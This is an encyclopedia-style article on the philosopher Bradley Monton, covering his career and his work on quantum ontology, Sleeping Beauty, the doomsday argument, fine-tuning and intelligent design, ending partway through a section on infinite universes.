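# Bradley Monton: career and work in philosophy of science, probability and decision theory

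## Who is Bradley Monton, and where has Monton worked?

Bradley Monton is an American philosopher of science. Other philosophers cite him mainly for three bodies of work. The earliest is a set of papers on what quantum mechanics implies about the basic contents of the world, especially whether the space we live in has three dimensions or vastly more. The second applies probability to questions about the universe and God. It includes the book *Seeking God in Science* (2009), in which Monton, an atheist, defended taking seriously intelligent design, the doctrine that an intelligent cause best explains some features of life or the universe. The third is a single paper, *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), on how much weight a rational person should give to extremely improbable outcomes. Monton took a doctorate at Princeton in 1999, then worked at the University of Kentucky and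 later the University of Colorado Boulder. He resigned from Colorado in 2015 and in 2022 gave Wuhan University in China as his affiliation.

### The fields

Philosophers of physics ask what the world would have to be like for a physical theory to be true. This question is hard to answer for quantum mechanics. Physicists make extremely accurate predictions using the wave function, a mathematical object that gives the state of a quantum system, but it is harder to settle what the wave function represents. For N particles, it assigns a value to every point in a space with 3N dimensions, because each point specifies three position coordinates for every particle. Two particles, for example, need six dimensions. Some philosophers think this 3N-dimensional space is the fundamental one, while others think it is a mathematical convenience. Both sides can accept the same experimental results, so their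 dispute is about ontology, or what exists.

Bayesian epistemology starts from the fact that belief comes in degrees. Most people are surer that the sun will rise tomorrow than that it will rain. Bayesian epistemologists call these degrees of belief credences and express them as probabilities between 0 (certainty that a claim is false) and 1 (certainty that it is true). They use the probability calculus to study how credences should fit together and change with evidence. For example, someone with credence 0.7 in rain tomorrow should have credence 0.3 in no rain.

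The standard rule for revising beliefs in light of new evidence is based on Bayes' theorem. Suppose that one coin in five in a bag has heads on both sides and the rest are fair. Anna draws a coin without looking, so her credence that it is double-headed is 0.2. She tosses it and it lands heads. A double-headed coin always lands heads and a fair one has an even chance of doing so, so her new credence should be 0.2 × 1 divided by (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5), which is one third. A second head raises it to one half. The rule is harder to apply to self-locating beliefs, which are beliefs about who, where or when one is. For example, a traveller who wakes on a night train may know the whole timetable and still not know what time it is.

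Decision theory studies how to choose when the results are uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a biology degree, which may lead to a lucrative job or to unemployment and crushing debt. The usual advice is to maximize expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is, and an option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If the degree has a 0.6 chance of an outcome worth 100 and a 0.4 chance of one worth −50, its expected utility is 60 − 20 = 40, so the advice is to prefer it to a safe job worth 30.

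Monton's 2019 paper concerns how people should choose, although economists often use expected utility theory to describe how people do choose. According to *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rival theories, expected utility theory is the prevailing account of instrumental rationality, meaning the choice of suitable means to one's ends. It faces four major challenges, one of which comes from outcomes of infinite or unbounded value.

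Philosophers of religion ask whether God exists, what would count as evidence either way, and what it is reasonable to believe in the meantime. An atheist can do this work as well as a believer. Much of the field's contact with science involves probability. If some feature of the universe is more likely given a designer than without one, learning of it should raise one's credence in a designer, by the same arithmetic as in the example of Anna's coin. Philosophers have long disputed whether any known feature meets this condition.

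### Rice, Princeton and Kentucky

Monton holds a BA from Rice University and a PhD from Princeton, according to the University of Colorado's *University Catalog 2012-2013* (2012). PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers and their publications, dates the doctorate to 1999. The year of the BA is unclear.

The dissertation, "Quantum Ontology and Quantum Observers", covers non-relativistic quantum mechanics, which leaves out Einstein's theory of relativity. Physicists and philosophers have proposed several interpretations of the mathematics, and several rival theories that alter it. Monton examined what exists according to the main ones and how they represent observers. Observers are a problem because the basic quantum equation, applied to a person reading an instrument, yields a superposition, a combination of several possible readings, although the person sees only one. In the abstract,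 Monton stated two main theses and added that the dissertation defends them only implicitly. The first is that the ontologies of the various interpretations and theories are "importantly incomplete".

Monton's next post was presumably at the University of Kentucky, some time between 1999 and 2006, when his Colorado post began, but the evidence is thin. Replying to a commenter on his blog, Monton (2010) recalled that he never met William Dembski, a leading advocate of intelligent design, while at Princeton, and first met him years later, when Dembski came to Kentucky for a debate. This suggests that Monton was at Kentucky some time after Princeton, but his rank and exact dates there are unclear.

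### Colorado, 2006 to 2015

The start date at Boulder comes from a newspaper report, *CU-Boulder investigating yet another philosophy professor* (Kuta, 2014), which also mentions two university fellowships. One reduced Monton's teaching load in 2007–08, and the other was for teaching honors courses in 2008–09. By the time of the 2012–13 catalog, Monton was an associate professor, the middle of the three usual professorial ranks in the United States.

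Monton had tenure by about 2009 and, by his own account, needed it. In *How Can an Atheist Defend Intelligent Design?*, a letter to a Polish journal, Monton (2022) described telling about 300 people at a talk in the philosophy department's public series that evolution was "most likely true". A colleague objected, in a long email to the whole department, that he should have said "extremely likely". Monton replied that the two claims are compatible, which is logically correct, but the colleague was objecting to what the weaker phrase suggests to listeners. Monton wrote that he would have lost his job if he had been on a renewable contract, though he added that tenure gives very limited protection in Colorado. This is one party's recollection, written thirteen years later.

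In November 2014 the philosophy news site Daily Nous reported, in *Monton Resigns from Colorado*, a settlement under which Monton would resign effective 1 June 2015. In return, the university would halt an investigation into possible violations of its policy on relationships with students. No finding was reported. Monton declined an interview with a local newspaper but forwarded it an email he had written, which said the agreement "will enable me to pursue other interests".

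### Since 2015

Monton stayed involved in academic philosophy after leaving Boulder. The 2018 masthead of the journal Philosophy of Science lists him on the editorial board, without an affiliation. Board members advise the editors and need not hold a university post, so the listing is evidence of his standing in the field but not of employment. The decision theory paper came out in Philosophers' Imprint in 2019. It is unclear what affiliation, if any, he held then.

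The 2022 letter has "Wuhan University" printed under Monton's name, with no rank, department or dates of appointment. The journal received the letter on 30 August 2022 and published it online on 22 September. Monton does not appear on an undated faculty list from Wuhan University's School of Philosophy, which covers professors, associate professors and lecturers and includes several philosophers from abroad. Some entries on that list cite work from 2021, so it cannot be much older than the letter. The appointment may have been a visiting one, in another part of the university, or outside the period of the list. It is also unclear where Monton worked between June 2015 and the Wuhan connection, and whether that connection continues.

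### How the subjects changed

Monton's publications are much easier to date than the jobs. The table gives a selection.

| Year | Work | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | "Quantum-Mechanical Self-Measurement" | Quantum mechanics |
| 1998 | "The Bare Theory Has No Clothes", with Jeffrey Bub and Rob Clifton | Quantum mechanics |
| 2001 | "Supererogatory Superluminality", with Brian Kierland | Faster-than-light influences |
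| 2002 | "Wave Function Ontology" | Quantum mechanics |
| 2003 | "The Doomsday Argument without Knowledge of Birth Rank" | Probability |
| 2004 | "The Problem of Ontology for Spontaneous Collapse Theories" | Quantum mechanics |
| 2005 | "Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs", with Brian Kierland | Probability |
| 2006 | "Quantum Mechanics and 3N-Dimensional Space" | Quantum mechanics |
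| 2006 | "God, Fine-Tuning, and the Problem of Old Evidence" | Probability and religion |
| 2009 | *Seeking God in Science* | Religion and science |
| 2011 | "Prolegomena to Any Future Physics-Based Metaphysics" | Physics and religion |
| 2013 | "Against 3N-Dimensional Space" | Quantum mechanics |
| 2013 | "An Atheistic Defence of Christian Science" | Religion and science |
| 2014 | "God Acts in the Quantum World" | Quantum mechanics and religion |
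| 2019 | *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* | Decision theory |

Most of these dates come from PhilPeople. The 2005 paper's date comes from a profile page of the East Asian Journal of Philosophy, and the fine-tuning paper's date comes from the philosophy blogger exapologist (2008). The bibliography of *The Meaning of the Wave Function* (2016), a book on the same problem, lists "Wave Function Ontology" and the two papers with "3N-dimensional space" in their titles.

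Monton's papers up to 2002 are about physics. Monton began publishing on probability in 2003 with the doomsday argument, in which one reasons from one's place in the order of human births to the conclusion that humanity may not last long. Work on religion followed in 2006, the year Monton moved to Boulder, and most of the publications listed from 2009 to 2014 are on that subject. Monton also continued to write about physics through 2014, publishing on 3N-dimensional space in 2002, 2006 and 2013. The 2014 chapter uses quantum mechanics to address how God could act in the world without breaking the laws of nature.

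Monton has also written on other subjects. In 2008 Monton and Chad Mohler wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on constructive empiricism, the view that science aims at theories that are right about what people can observe, whether or not they are right about the rest. A 2009 paper argues that backwards time travel is possible without causal loops (cases where an event helps to cause itself). Monton's abstract for a 2013 handbook chapter on pseudoscience reads, in full, "I insightfully discuss the question: what is pseudoscience?"

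Descriptions of Monton's specialties from his Colorado years match this range. A 2011 post on the blog Secular Outpost, *LINK*, listed philosophy of religion, philosophy of science (especially physics), probabilistic epistemology and philosophy of time. In 2014 Kuta, working from Monton's curriculum vitae, listed the philosophy of science, religion and time. Neither list includes decision theory. Decision theorists cite Monton for only one paper, which appeared four years after he left Boulder, while his work on quantum mechanics began in graduate school.

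## What did Monton argue about quantum mechanics?

If one particle in a room is at position (1, 2, 3), where the numbers give length, breadth and height, and a second is at (1, 2, 4), the six numbers together pick out a single point, (1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 4), in a six-dimensional space that physicists call a configuration space. For classical particles, this space is a bookkeeping device, because the point contains the same information as the two positions. It is harder to dispense with in quantum mechanics, because the pair's wave function is defined on this space. If the particles are entangled, the state of the pair is more than the states of its two members, so no pair of separate waves in the room carries the same information as the wave function. *Wave Function Realism and the Mathematization of Nature. A Phenomenological Perspective* (2026) estimates that the universe contains about 10⁸⁰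 particles, so its wave function needs a space of roughly 3 × 10⁸⁰ dimensions.

Erwin Schrödinger, who introduced the wave function in 1926, wanted it to describe something in ordinary space. As Romano and Badino (2026) recount in *Schrödinger's Legacy*, he proposed that it gives the density of electric charge, but physicists preferred Max Born's statistical reading, on which it gives the probabilities of measurement results. Seventy years later, the philosopher David Albert argued instead that because the wave function is basic to the theory, the space it evolves in is the space we live in, and our impression of three dimensions is "somehow flatly illusory". Monton called this position the wave function ontology, though most philosophers now call it wave function realism.

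### The argument of 2002

In *Wave Function Ontology*, Monton (2002) asked what could make it true, in Albert's world, that a cat is in a box. A defender of Albert's view might say that facts about cats and boxes supervene on the state of the larger space, meaning that they could not differ unless that state did. Monton granted for the sake of argument that facts about one space can supervene on facts about another, but argued that facts about cats and boxes do not supervene on the state of the larger space.

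His reason is that nothing in the larger space labels its axes. If the first three numbers of the point (1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 4) locate one particle and the last three locate the other, in the usual order, the particles are 1 unit apart. If the last three are read backwards, the second particle is at (4, 2, 1) and the particles are about 3.6 units apart, although the point in six dimensions is the same. The six numbers could also be read as the positions of three particles on a flat surface. For a universe of particles, there are vastly more possible readings. Some contain a cat in a box, others contain nothing like a cat or a box, and the state of the larger space does not single out any of them. Monton also considered whether masses and charges could serve as labels. He replied that at best they show which three axes go with which particle, but not the order within each three, which is all that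 changed in the two-particle example.

Albert had already suggested a way to choose between readings of the axes. The Hamiltonian, the expression for a system's energy that determines how its wave function changes, includes terms for forces between particles. Those terms describe ordinary forces that depend on distance on one reading, and nothing familiar on the others. Monton accepted this but replied that naturalness depends on how we judge the readings, and that they are all equally unreal if there is no three-dimensional space. He thought this reply decisive, which seems too strong. The form of the Hamiltonian is a feature of how the wave function behaves, whoever judges it, and a defender can say that for there to be a cat in a box, it is enough that the wave function behaves as if there were one. The dispute is then about that claim, which the unlabelled axes don't settle.

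Monton conceded that a theory could make everyday claims false and still be tenable if it predicted the right experiences. But he questioned whether anyone in Albert's world would have experiences. Some principle would have to connect the wave function with minds, and it would have to specify how to read the axes. If the principle could have been different while the physical facts stayed the same, then minds are something beyond the physical world, which is dualism. If it could not have been different, then some worlds that seem possible, with a certain wave function and no minds, are impossible. Monton found both results undesirable. But many materialists already accept something like the second, since they hold that an exact physical copy of a living brain must have a mind, even if we can easily imagine one without.

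### Particles with a shared property

In *Quantum Mechanics and 3N-Dimensional Space*, Monton (2006) argued that quantum mechanics is about N particles in three-dimensional space. He held that the wave function is no more a physical thing than the number 2 is, and that it represents a property all the particles have together.

The argument for such a property starts from a common rule for interpreting quantum states. If a measurement of some quantity is certain to give one particular value, the system is in an eigenstate of that quantity and, according to the rule, really has that value. Monton assumed that a closed system, such as the whole universe, has a "pure" quantum state, which is always an eigenstate of some quantity, even if that quantity has no name. The system therefore always has at least one definite property, and that property carries all the information in the wave function.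 In *Against 3N-Dimensional Space* (2013), Monton compared this property to colour. We can represent an object's colour as a point in a multidimensional colour space without supposing that the object, or anything else, is located there.

Monton argued for this picture from the maxim that we should not accept a theory that radically revises everyday beliefs when an equally good theory does not. He thought Albert's view was worse in this respect than the sceptical hypothesis that we are brains in vats, because a brain in a vat is at least right to think that it has a three-dimensional brain. The maxim supports Monton's picture only if the two theories are equally good, which is open to doubt because the shared property does not reduce to properties of individual particles and can be specified only by writing down the wave function. Monton considered the objection about holism, but it did not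 persuade him.

Monton also had two fallback positions. One drops the property and puts the wave function into the law of motion, so systems with different wave functions obey different laws. The other accepts both spaces, which he found strange because particles in one space and a field in the other would evolve in step with no causal connection between them.

### Lewis, Ney and the current debate

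In 2004 Peter Lewis, a philosopher of physics, tried to treat the wave function as real without giving up a three-dimensional world. He argued that the Hamiltonian keeps its form only if every particle's three axes are shifted or rotated in the same way, so choosing three axes fixes all 3N of them. In that sense configuration space is three-dimensional. Monton replied that the number of dimensions is a matter of topology and does not depend on the laws of physics. By the mathematical definition, the space has 3N dimensions. He granted that Lewis had found a unique way to match the wave function with particles, but said it was not clear that a match with particles that do not exist would produce minds. Monton's 2002 argument had depended on the match being ambiguous, a claim he now gave up. In *Dimension and Illusion* (2010), Lewis argued for the reverse of Albert's position, that the world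 really is three-dimensional and the 3N-dimensional appearance is something like an illusion.

A more common defence today is that three-dimensional objects are real but emergent, as David Wallace and Christopher Timpson proposed in 2010. Monton replied that, if their point is that we experience such objects, a brain in a vat also experiences hands but has none. If they mean that the structure of the wave function produces the objects by itself, he wanted to see the argument and doubted that there could be a sound one, though this reply mostly just states his disagreement. Albert has dropped the talk of illusion in later work, as Myrvold notes in a critical history of the view.

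The view's most prominent recent defender is Alyssa Ney, who published a book on it in 2021. Her main motive, unlike Albert's, is to keep the world separable. Entanglement seems to make it non-separable, because the states of two distant regions do not determine the state of the whole. A field in the higher-dimensional space has a value at each point, and those values together determine the whole state. Ney agrees with Monton that mere correspondence between the wave function and particles does not explain how the wave function could make up a table, and she credits him and Tim Maudlin with this point in the abstract of her chapter *The Causal Role of Macroscopic Objects*. Her own explanation uses partial instantiation, the idea that the wave function can realise a three-dimensional arrangement to a degree.

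Ney also faces a worry about evidence. Physicists test quantum mechanics by looking at three-dimensional things, such as pointers and computer readouts, so if the theory implied that there were no such things, it would undermine its own evidence. Sider (2024) discusses this problem in *3D in high D*. Ney (2015), in *Fundamental physical ontologies and the constraint of empirical coherence*, defended wave function realism against this charge, but also criticised earlier defenders who had answered it by treating three-dimensional objects as derivative.

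Philosophers have not settled the matter. *Antirealism in sheep's clothing* (2025) argues that Ney's version falls short of scientific realism. The 2026 paper with the estimate of 3 × 10⁸⁰ dimensions raises a problem close to Monton's, which is how ordinary space could emerge from one so different. It adds that non-relativistic quantum mechanics is not a fundamental theory. *Multi-field as a Determinable* (2025) discusses a middle position that keeps Monton's three dimensions but treats the wave function as physical, as a "multi-field" in ordinary space. A multi-field takes its values at N points together, rather than at each single point as an ordinary field does.

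### Collapse theories and the marbles

Earlier, as a graduate student, Monton had worked on theories that alter the mathematics of quantum mechanics. The usual equation leaves a measured object in a superposition of results. Spontaneous collapse theories remove the superposition by making wave functions localise at random, with no special role for measurement. In the best-known theory, GRW (named after Giancarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber), each particle has a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ per second of a "hit", which concentrates the wave function within about 10⁻⁵ centimetres. A lone particle is hit about once every thirty million years on average, but a marble, with something like 10²³ particles, is hit about a hundred million times a second. Because the positions of the marble's particles are correlated, a single hit localises the whole marble.

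The localisation is never complete, because a little of the wave function always remains elsewhere in "tails" that stretch to infinity. Under the strict rule, then, no marble is ever in a box. Albert and Barry Loewer therefore proposed a looser rule, under which a particle is in a region if nearly all of its squared amplitude, which gives the probability of finding it there, lies in that region. In *Losing Your Marbles in Wavefunction Collapse Theories*, Clifton and Monton (1999) called the extension of this rule to many particles the fuzzy link.

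Lewis had found a problem with this rule in 1997. Suppose the threshold is 0.999 and each marble has probability 0.999999 of being found in the box. Each marble meets the threshold, so each is in the box. But for ten million marbles that do not interact, the probability of finding them all in the box is 0.999999 to the power of ten million, or about 0.00005. By the same rule, it is false that all the marbles are in the box, even though each one is. Lewis concluded that arithmetic would fail for ordinary objects if GRW were true.

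Ghirardi and Angelo Bassi replied that GRW would destroy such a state within a split second. Rob Clifton, a philosopher of physics at Pittsburgh, and Monton showed that it would not. Marbles that do not interact collapse independently, and Lewis had already assumed that each was as well localised as GRW could make it. If one marble jumps out of the box, the same problem arises for the statement that this marble is out and all the rest are in. Ghirardi and Bassi also calculated that the tails for real one-gram marbles are so small that the universe does not contain enough matter to make enough marbles for the problem to arise. Clifton and Monton accepted the calculation but thought this was a lucky fact about our universe that would not hold in a larger one.

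Clifton and Monton answered that no one could ever observe the failure. Counting is a physical process that links the marbles to the instruments or brain cells that record the result. This large combined system collapses almost at once into a state in which the records agree. If the counter shows one marble fewer than ten million, then the separate check on some marble shows it outside the box. The rule of logic that several statements are true together if each is true fails only while nobody is counting. Clifton and Monton accepted this because they suggested treating the fuzzy link as a convention for talking about particles, in a world that fundamentally contains only wave functions. They defended that tentative view again in *Counting Marbles With 'Accessible' Mass Density* (1999).

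Monton soon changed his mind. *The Problem of Ontology for Spontaneous Collapse Theories* (2004) argues against an ontology of the wave function alone and holds that the link to ordinary objects describes something real. On that view, a hidden anomaly is a strange fact about the world, so Monton rejected the fuzzy link.

The alternative was to use mass. From the wave function one can calculate an average mass for each small region of ordinary space. Ghirardi and colleagues called this mass accessible where the spread around the average is very small compared with the average, and said that objects are where their accessible mass is. In *Dynamical Reduction Models* Bassi and Ghirardi argue that this removes the counting anomaly, since tails contain no accessible mass. But *The Quantum Measurement Problem* (2007), a review of the field, describes a problem that Clifton and Monton had helped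 to identify, the "location anomaly". By the accessible mass criterion all ten million marbles are in the box, yet by the ordinary quantum probabilities a search would almost certainly find at least one outside. In his 2004 paper Monton rejects accessible mass too and prefers "mass density simpliciter", which counts all the mass, accessible or not, including the traces in the tails.

Monton defended an account of GRW in terms of mass spread through space, and in 2006 he defended a world of particles. Both views describe a three-dimensional world, and he thought the full account depends on which version of quantum mechanics one adopts. Mass density is still considered a viable option. *Demystifying Relativistic Quantum Collapse* (2026) lists it as one of two main proposals for what collapse theories are about, along with "flashes", which are point-like events at the centres of collapses.

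### Constructive empiricism and divine action

Monton did not think that quantum mechanics was true. It conflicts with general relativity over how gravity affects clocks, and he distrusted metaphysics based on unfinished physics. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism allows someone to ask what a theory says without believing it. On this view, someone who accepts a theory interprets its claims about electrons literally but needs to believe only what it implies about observable things.

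James Ladyman argued that constructive empiricism's reliance on the word "observable" conflicts with van Fraassen's denial that nature contains facts about mere possibilities. Jupiter's moons count as observable because we would see them if we were close enough, which is a claim about what would happen. Monton and van Fraassen replied in "Constructive Empiricism and Modal Nominalism" (2003) that such conditionals need only ordinary facts about moons and human eyes, together with whatever the speaker's context holds fixed. The central question in the exchange is whether context can help settle them without bringing possibility back in. Monton's Stanford Encyclopedia entry with Chad Mohler covers this objection among others.

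"God Acts in the Quantum World" (2014) considers how God could act through quantum chance. God could change the course of events under deterministic laws only by breaking them, but laws that involve chance could leave room to intervene. GRW gives only probabilities for where the hits occur, and because of the tails hardly any place has a probability of exactly zero. God could therefore move a marble out of a closed box by choosing where the hits occur, without causing any event that the theory rules out. If God did this often, though, the hits would no longer match the predicted frequencies. This kind of action also requires the chance to be real. In David Bohm's deterministic version of quantum mechanics, God would have to choose the particles' starting positions instead.

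## How did Monton apply probability to the universe, God and intelligent design?

### Sleeping Beauty

Bayes' theorem can be used to revise a credence after learning something, but not after forgetting something. The best-known puzzle about credence and forgetting is Sleeping Beauty. On Sunday researchers put Beauty to sleep. They wake her on Monday, then send her back to sleep with a drug that erases her memory of waking. Next they toss a fair coin. If it lands heads they let her sleep on, and if it lands tails they wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows the plan, but when she wakes she cannot tell which day it is. The puzzle is what her credence in heads should be at that point. Adam Elga argued for 1/3 in 2000 and David Lewis for 1/2 in 2001. Most philosophers who have published on the puzzle agree with Elga.

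Kierland and Monton (2005) defended both answers in *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*. They gave a true claim the value 1 and a false claim the value 0, and measured the inaccuracy of a credence as the square of its distance from that value. Under this measure, a forecaster minimizes her expected inaccuracy by reporting her actual credence. Suppose she thinks rain has a 0.8 chance. Her expected inaccuracy is 0.16 if she reports 0.8 and 0.2 if she claims certainty. With plain distance, the figures would be 0.32 and 0.2, so she would do better to claim certainty.

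Now let Beauty's credence in heads be h. If the coin lands heads she wakes once, with inaccuracy (1 − h)². If it lands tails she wakes twice, with inaccuracy h² each time. Adding up the wakings gives an expected total inaccuracy of

½(1 − h)² + ½(2h²),

which is lowest when h is 1/3. Averaging over the two tails wakings removes the factor of 2 and gives

½(1 − h)² + ½h²,

which is lowest when h is 1/2. Beauty might aim at the lower total because every one of her opinions matters to her. Or she might care only about the opinion she has now, and use the average because she doesn't know which waking this is. Kierland and Monton found no conclusive argument for either aim and concluded that neither side is wrong.

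They were firmer about a variant in which God tosses the coin and, on tails, creates an exact duplicate of Beauty on a duplicate Earth. They thought her credence in heads must be 1/2, since in forming her beliefs she has no reason to trade her own accuracy for someone else's. They also thought the reasoning behind 1/3 leads to implausible results. With 999 duplicates, it would put her credence in heads at about one in a thousand. It would also make anyone who gave the slightest credence to the idea that the world splits into a billion copies every second almost sure of it just by waiting.

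Both formulas weight heads and tails equally because the coin is fair. An advocate of 1/3 can reply that if Beauty's credence in heads on waking should be 1/3, she should weight heads by 1/3 and tails by 2/3 when she estimates the inaccuracy of her current opinion. The average then no longer favours 1/2. Accuracy alone doesn't settle the puzzle, and later writers often cite the paper for that point.

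### The doomsday argument

Suppose the total number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and your credence in the smaller total is 0.05. You then learn that you are the 60 billionth human. If you should reason as though you were a random sample from all humans, your chance of having that birth rank is 1 in 200 billion on the first hypothesis and 1 in 200 trillion, a thousand times smaller, on the second. By Bayes' theorem, your credence in the smaller total should rise to 50/(50 + 0.95), or about 0.98, which means that humanity will probably end fairly soon.

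One reply to the doomsday argument is that your existence is evidence for many observers, because you are more likely to exist if there are more of them. This principle, the Self-Indication Assumption, favours the larger total by a factor of a thousand and exactly cancels the argument. Nick Bostrom objected with a story about two theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A "presumptuous philosopher" tells the physicists to call off their experiment because the theory with more observers is a trillion times likelier. Nobody in the story knows their birth rank, so no doomsday argument seems available to cancel the shift.

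Monton replied in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank* (written in 2002, published in 2003) that the argument does not require knowing your birth rank. It works with any property you know you have, provided the same number of people have it under both hypotheses. His example was being alone at a certain address in Lexington, Kentucky, during one minute of 9 April 2002. The chance that a randomly chosen human is that person is again 1 in 200 billion or 1 in 200 trillion, depending on the hypothesis, so the doomsday shift returns and cancels the philosopher's shift.

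Bradley (2005), in *No doomsday argument without knowledge of birth rank*, defended Bostrom and argued that Monton's construction fails. Bostrom and Ćirković (2003) held that one can consistently reject both the doomsday argument and the Self-Indication Assumption. Monton's reply depends on both theories predicting the same number of people in your situation. That is reasonable for two forecasts about the future of one planet, but less so for two theories about the size of the universe, because the larger universe may contain more copies of Lexington, and so more people in your situation.

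### Fine-tuning and old evidence

Some constants in the laws of physics, such as the strength of gravity, seem to permit life only within a narrow range of values. Many theists take this as evidence for God. Let G be the claim that God exists and L the claim that the universe permits life. Bayes' rule gives the credence in G after learning L:

P(G | L) = P(L | G) × P(G) / P(L).

The vertical bar means "given". If L is more likely given that God exists than given that God does not, learning L raises the credence in G. But everyone already knows that the universe permits life, so P(L) and P(L | G) are both 1, and the credence in G does not change.

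This is the problem of old evidence, which also arises in science. Astronomers had measured a slow drift in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein's general relativity, yet physicists rightly counted the drift in the theory's favour. In *God, Fine-Tuning, and the Problem of Old Evidence*, Monton (2006) adopted a common solution, which is to work out the credences one would have without knowing the evidence and then apply Bayes' rule to them. He called these credences ur-probabilities. He thought this approach made the fine-tuning argument stronger than any published version. He also argued that the argument works best with personal credences, since nobody has statistics on universes and there is no neutral way to spread probability evenly over an infinite range of constants.

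Monton then found a gap in the argument. Most believers already rely on facts that require life, such as the human eye, consciousness or the biblical accounts of Jesus. If they imagine not knowing that life is possible, they must set those reasons aside too, so their ur-probability for God should be much lower than their present credence. Suppose a woman's present credence is 0.5 and her ur-probability is 0.1, and that she would expect a life-permitting universe with probability 0.9 if God exists and 0.1 if not. By Bayes' rule, learning that the universe permits life raises her probability for God from 0.1 to 0.5, her present credence. Learning about fine-tuning raises it further only if it lowers the probability she gives to a life-permitting universe without God. If that probability falls from 0.1 to 0.01, her credence in God rises to about 0.91.

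Monton argued that whether fine-tuning should raise a person's probability that God exists depends on how she imagines her ignorance. If she keeps the laws of physics and forgets the constants, learning that the constants are fine-tuned for life should affect her judgement. If she keeps the types of particle and forgets the laws, she is already considering a vast range of lifeless universes, so a discovery about the constants in one set of laws makes no difference. Monton found no rule of rationality that favours forgetting only the constants. He concluded that it is reasonable to be unmoved by fine-tuning, though he granted that being moved is reasonable too. He did not think that a hypothesis of many universes refutes the argument for God, because evidence can support two hypotheses at once.

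Monton allowed that most people would expect God to create a universe with life. Philosophers still dispute this premise of the fine-tuning argument. Sceptical theists answer the problem of evil by denying that we have much insight into what God would do. This seems to rule out the premise, but Boyce (2026) argues that they can still endorse the fine-tuning argument.

### Can intelligent design be science?

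In *Seeking God in Science*, Monton (2009) argued that intelligent design deserves serious consideration as a scientific theory, although he thinks it is probably false. He spent much of the first chapter defining the doctrine. The Discovery Institute, its main promoter, says that an intelligent cause best explains certain features of the universe and of living things. According to Betenson's review of the book, Monton objected that the existence of buildings would make this trivially true. His own definition covers global features of the universe and innate features of living things, and requires that the designer not be biologically related to those living things. It leaves open whether the designer is supernatural. Betenson doubted that many advocates would recognise this definition, and called it "Bradley Monton's intelligent design".

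The second chapter concerns *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District*, the 2005 case in which Judge John E. Jones III ruled that intelligent design is religion and not science. The ruling relied partly on methodological naturalism, the rule that scientists should explain the world only by natural causes. The philosopher Robert Pennock had defended this rule as essential to science. He argued that a being unconstrained by natural laws could produce any result, so no test could count against it. Monton answered that the rule would turn science from a search for truth into a search for the best naturalistic theory, because scientists would have to ignore any evidence that pointed to a supernatural cause.

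Pennock's point applies to a bare claim that some unspecified designer acted, but it has less force against a hypothesis that says what the designer would do, which can make some observations likelier than others. *An Atheist Defends Intelligent-Design Creationism*, a review on The Panda's Thumb, a blog critical of creationism, took a middle position. It argued that scientists already investigate alleged miracles with ordinary methods, and might tentatively accept a supernatural explanation if enough cases resisted every natural one. The reviewer agreed with Monton that the evidence matters more than the label, but thought the evidence made intelligent design as useless as phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things released. Sarkar, in a review of *Seeking God in Science*, complained that neither Monton nor Pennock defined "supernatural" precisely, and noted that Larry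 Laudan had in 1982 criticised sharp tests for what counts as science.

*An Atheistic Defence of Christian Science* (2013), a response to a book by Alvin Plantinga, argues that Christians should do science from the evidence they accept as Christians, and that atheists can agree with this. The title does not refer to the Church of Christ, Scientist. Monton proposed an "ecumenical" science in which supporters of rival research programmes, including religious ones, argue for and against them.

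Monton is an atheist, but he accepts that there could be evidence for a designer. In the 2022 letter he imagined physicists measuring the fine-structure constant, which gives the strength of the electromagnetic force, to a thousand digits. They now know it to about twelve, as roughly 1/137.035999206. If every digit of the denominator after the sixteenth turned out to be zero, Monton would conclude that finite beings had probably designed our universe, perhaps as a computer simulation, because a programmer has to stop typing at some point and an all-powerful God does not. Intelligent design would then be true, and he would still be an atheist. The example supports his claim that atheism and intelligent design are compatible, but it differs greatly from the biological arguments at issue in Dover.

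### Why Monton rejects the conclusion, and the case for schools

The third chapter rates several arguments for design as "somewhat plausible", including fine-tuning, the origin of life and the possibility that we live in a simulation. These arguments made Monton less certain of his atheism without overturning it. De Ridder, in a favourable review of *Seeking God in Science*, points out that Monton, unusually, accepted that a designer is the best explanation of some features of the universe but thought those features might have no explanation at all. The Panda's Thumb reviewer thought this amounted to defending a bad argument for lack of a better one. The inference Monton refused, from best explanation to truth, is indeed weak, since the best of several poor explanations can still be improbable.

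Monton had once thought that teaching intelligent design would be bad pedagogy, but he reversed this view in the last chapter. He argued that students learn science better by weighing arguments than by memorising results, that they will hear about intelligent design anyway, and that a teacher can discuss it without preaching. According to de Ridder, Monton also said that only long-term studies of students could show whether such lessons help or harm them.

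Sarkar found only one of Monton's arguments interesting, that intelligent design would be a useful foil for teaching scientific method. Sarkar objected that even if it were, it is unclear why teachers should choose a manufactured controversy over a real one, such as the dispute among biologists about how much evolution owes to selection. Betenson doubted that school teachers know enough physics, biology and philosophy to teach Monton's lessons, and expected schools to use textbooks like *Of Pandas and People*, the book at issue in Dover. The Panda's Thumb called the proposal right in principle and "dead wrong" in practice. These objections are stronger than the ones about the definition of science. Monton could set aside the movement's motives when he assessed its arguments, but a school board has to consider who will teach the lessons and from what materials.

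### The infinite universe

Monton's main reply to arguments from the improbability of life draws on cosmology. Suppose an event has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ on any one planet, and there are 10¹⁰⁰¹ planets where it could happen independently. The expected number of occurrences is 10¹⁰⁰¹ × 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10. The probability that it happens nowhere is (1 − 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰) raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰¹, which is about e⁻¹⁰, or 0.00005, so it is about 99.995% certain to happen somewhere. If there are infinitely many planets, we should expect it to happen infinitely often.

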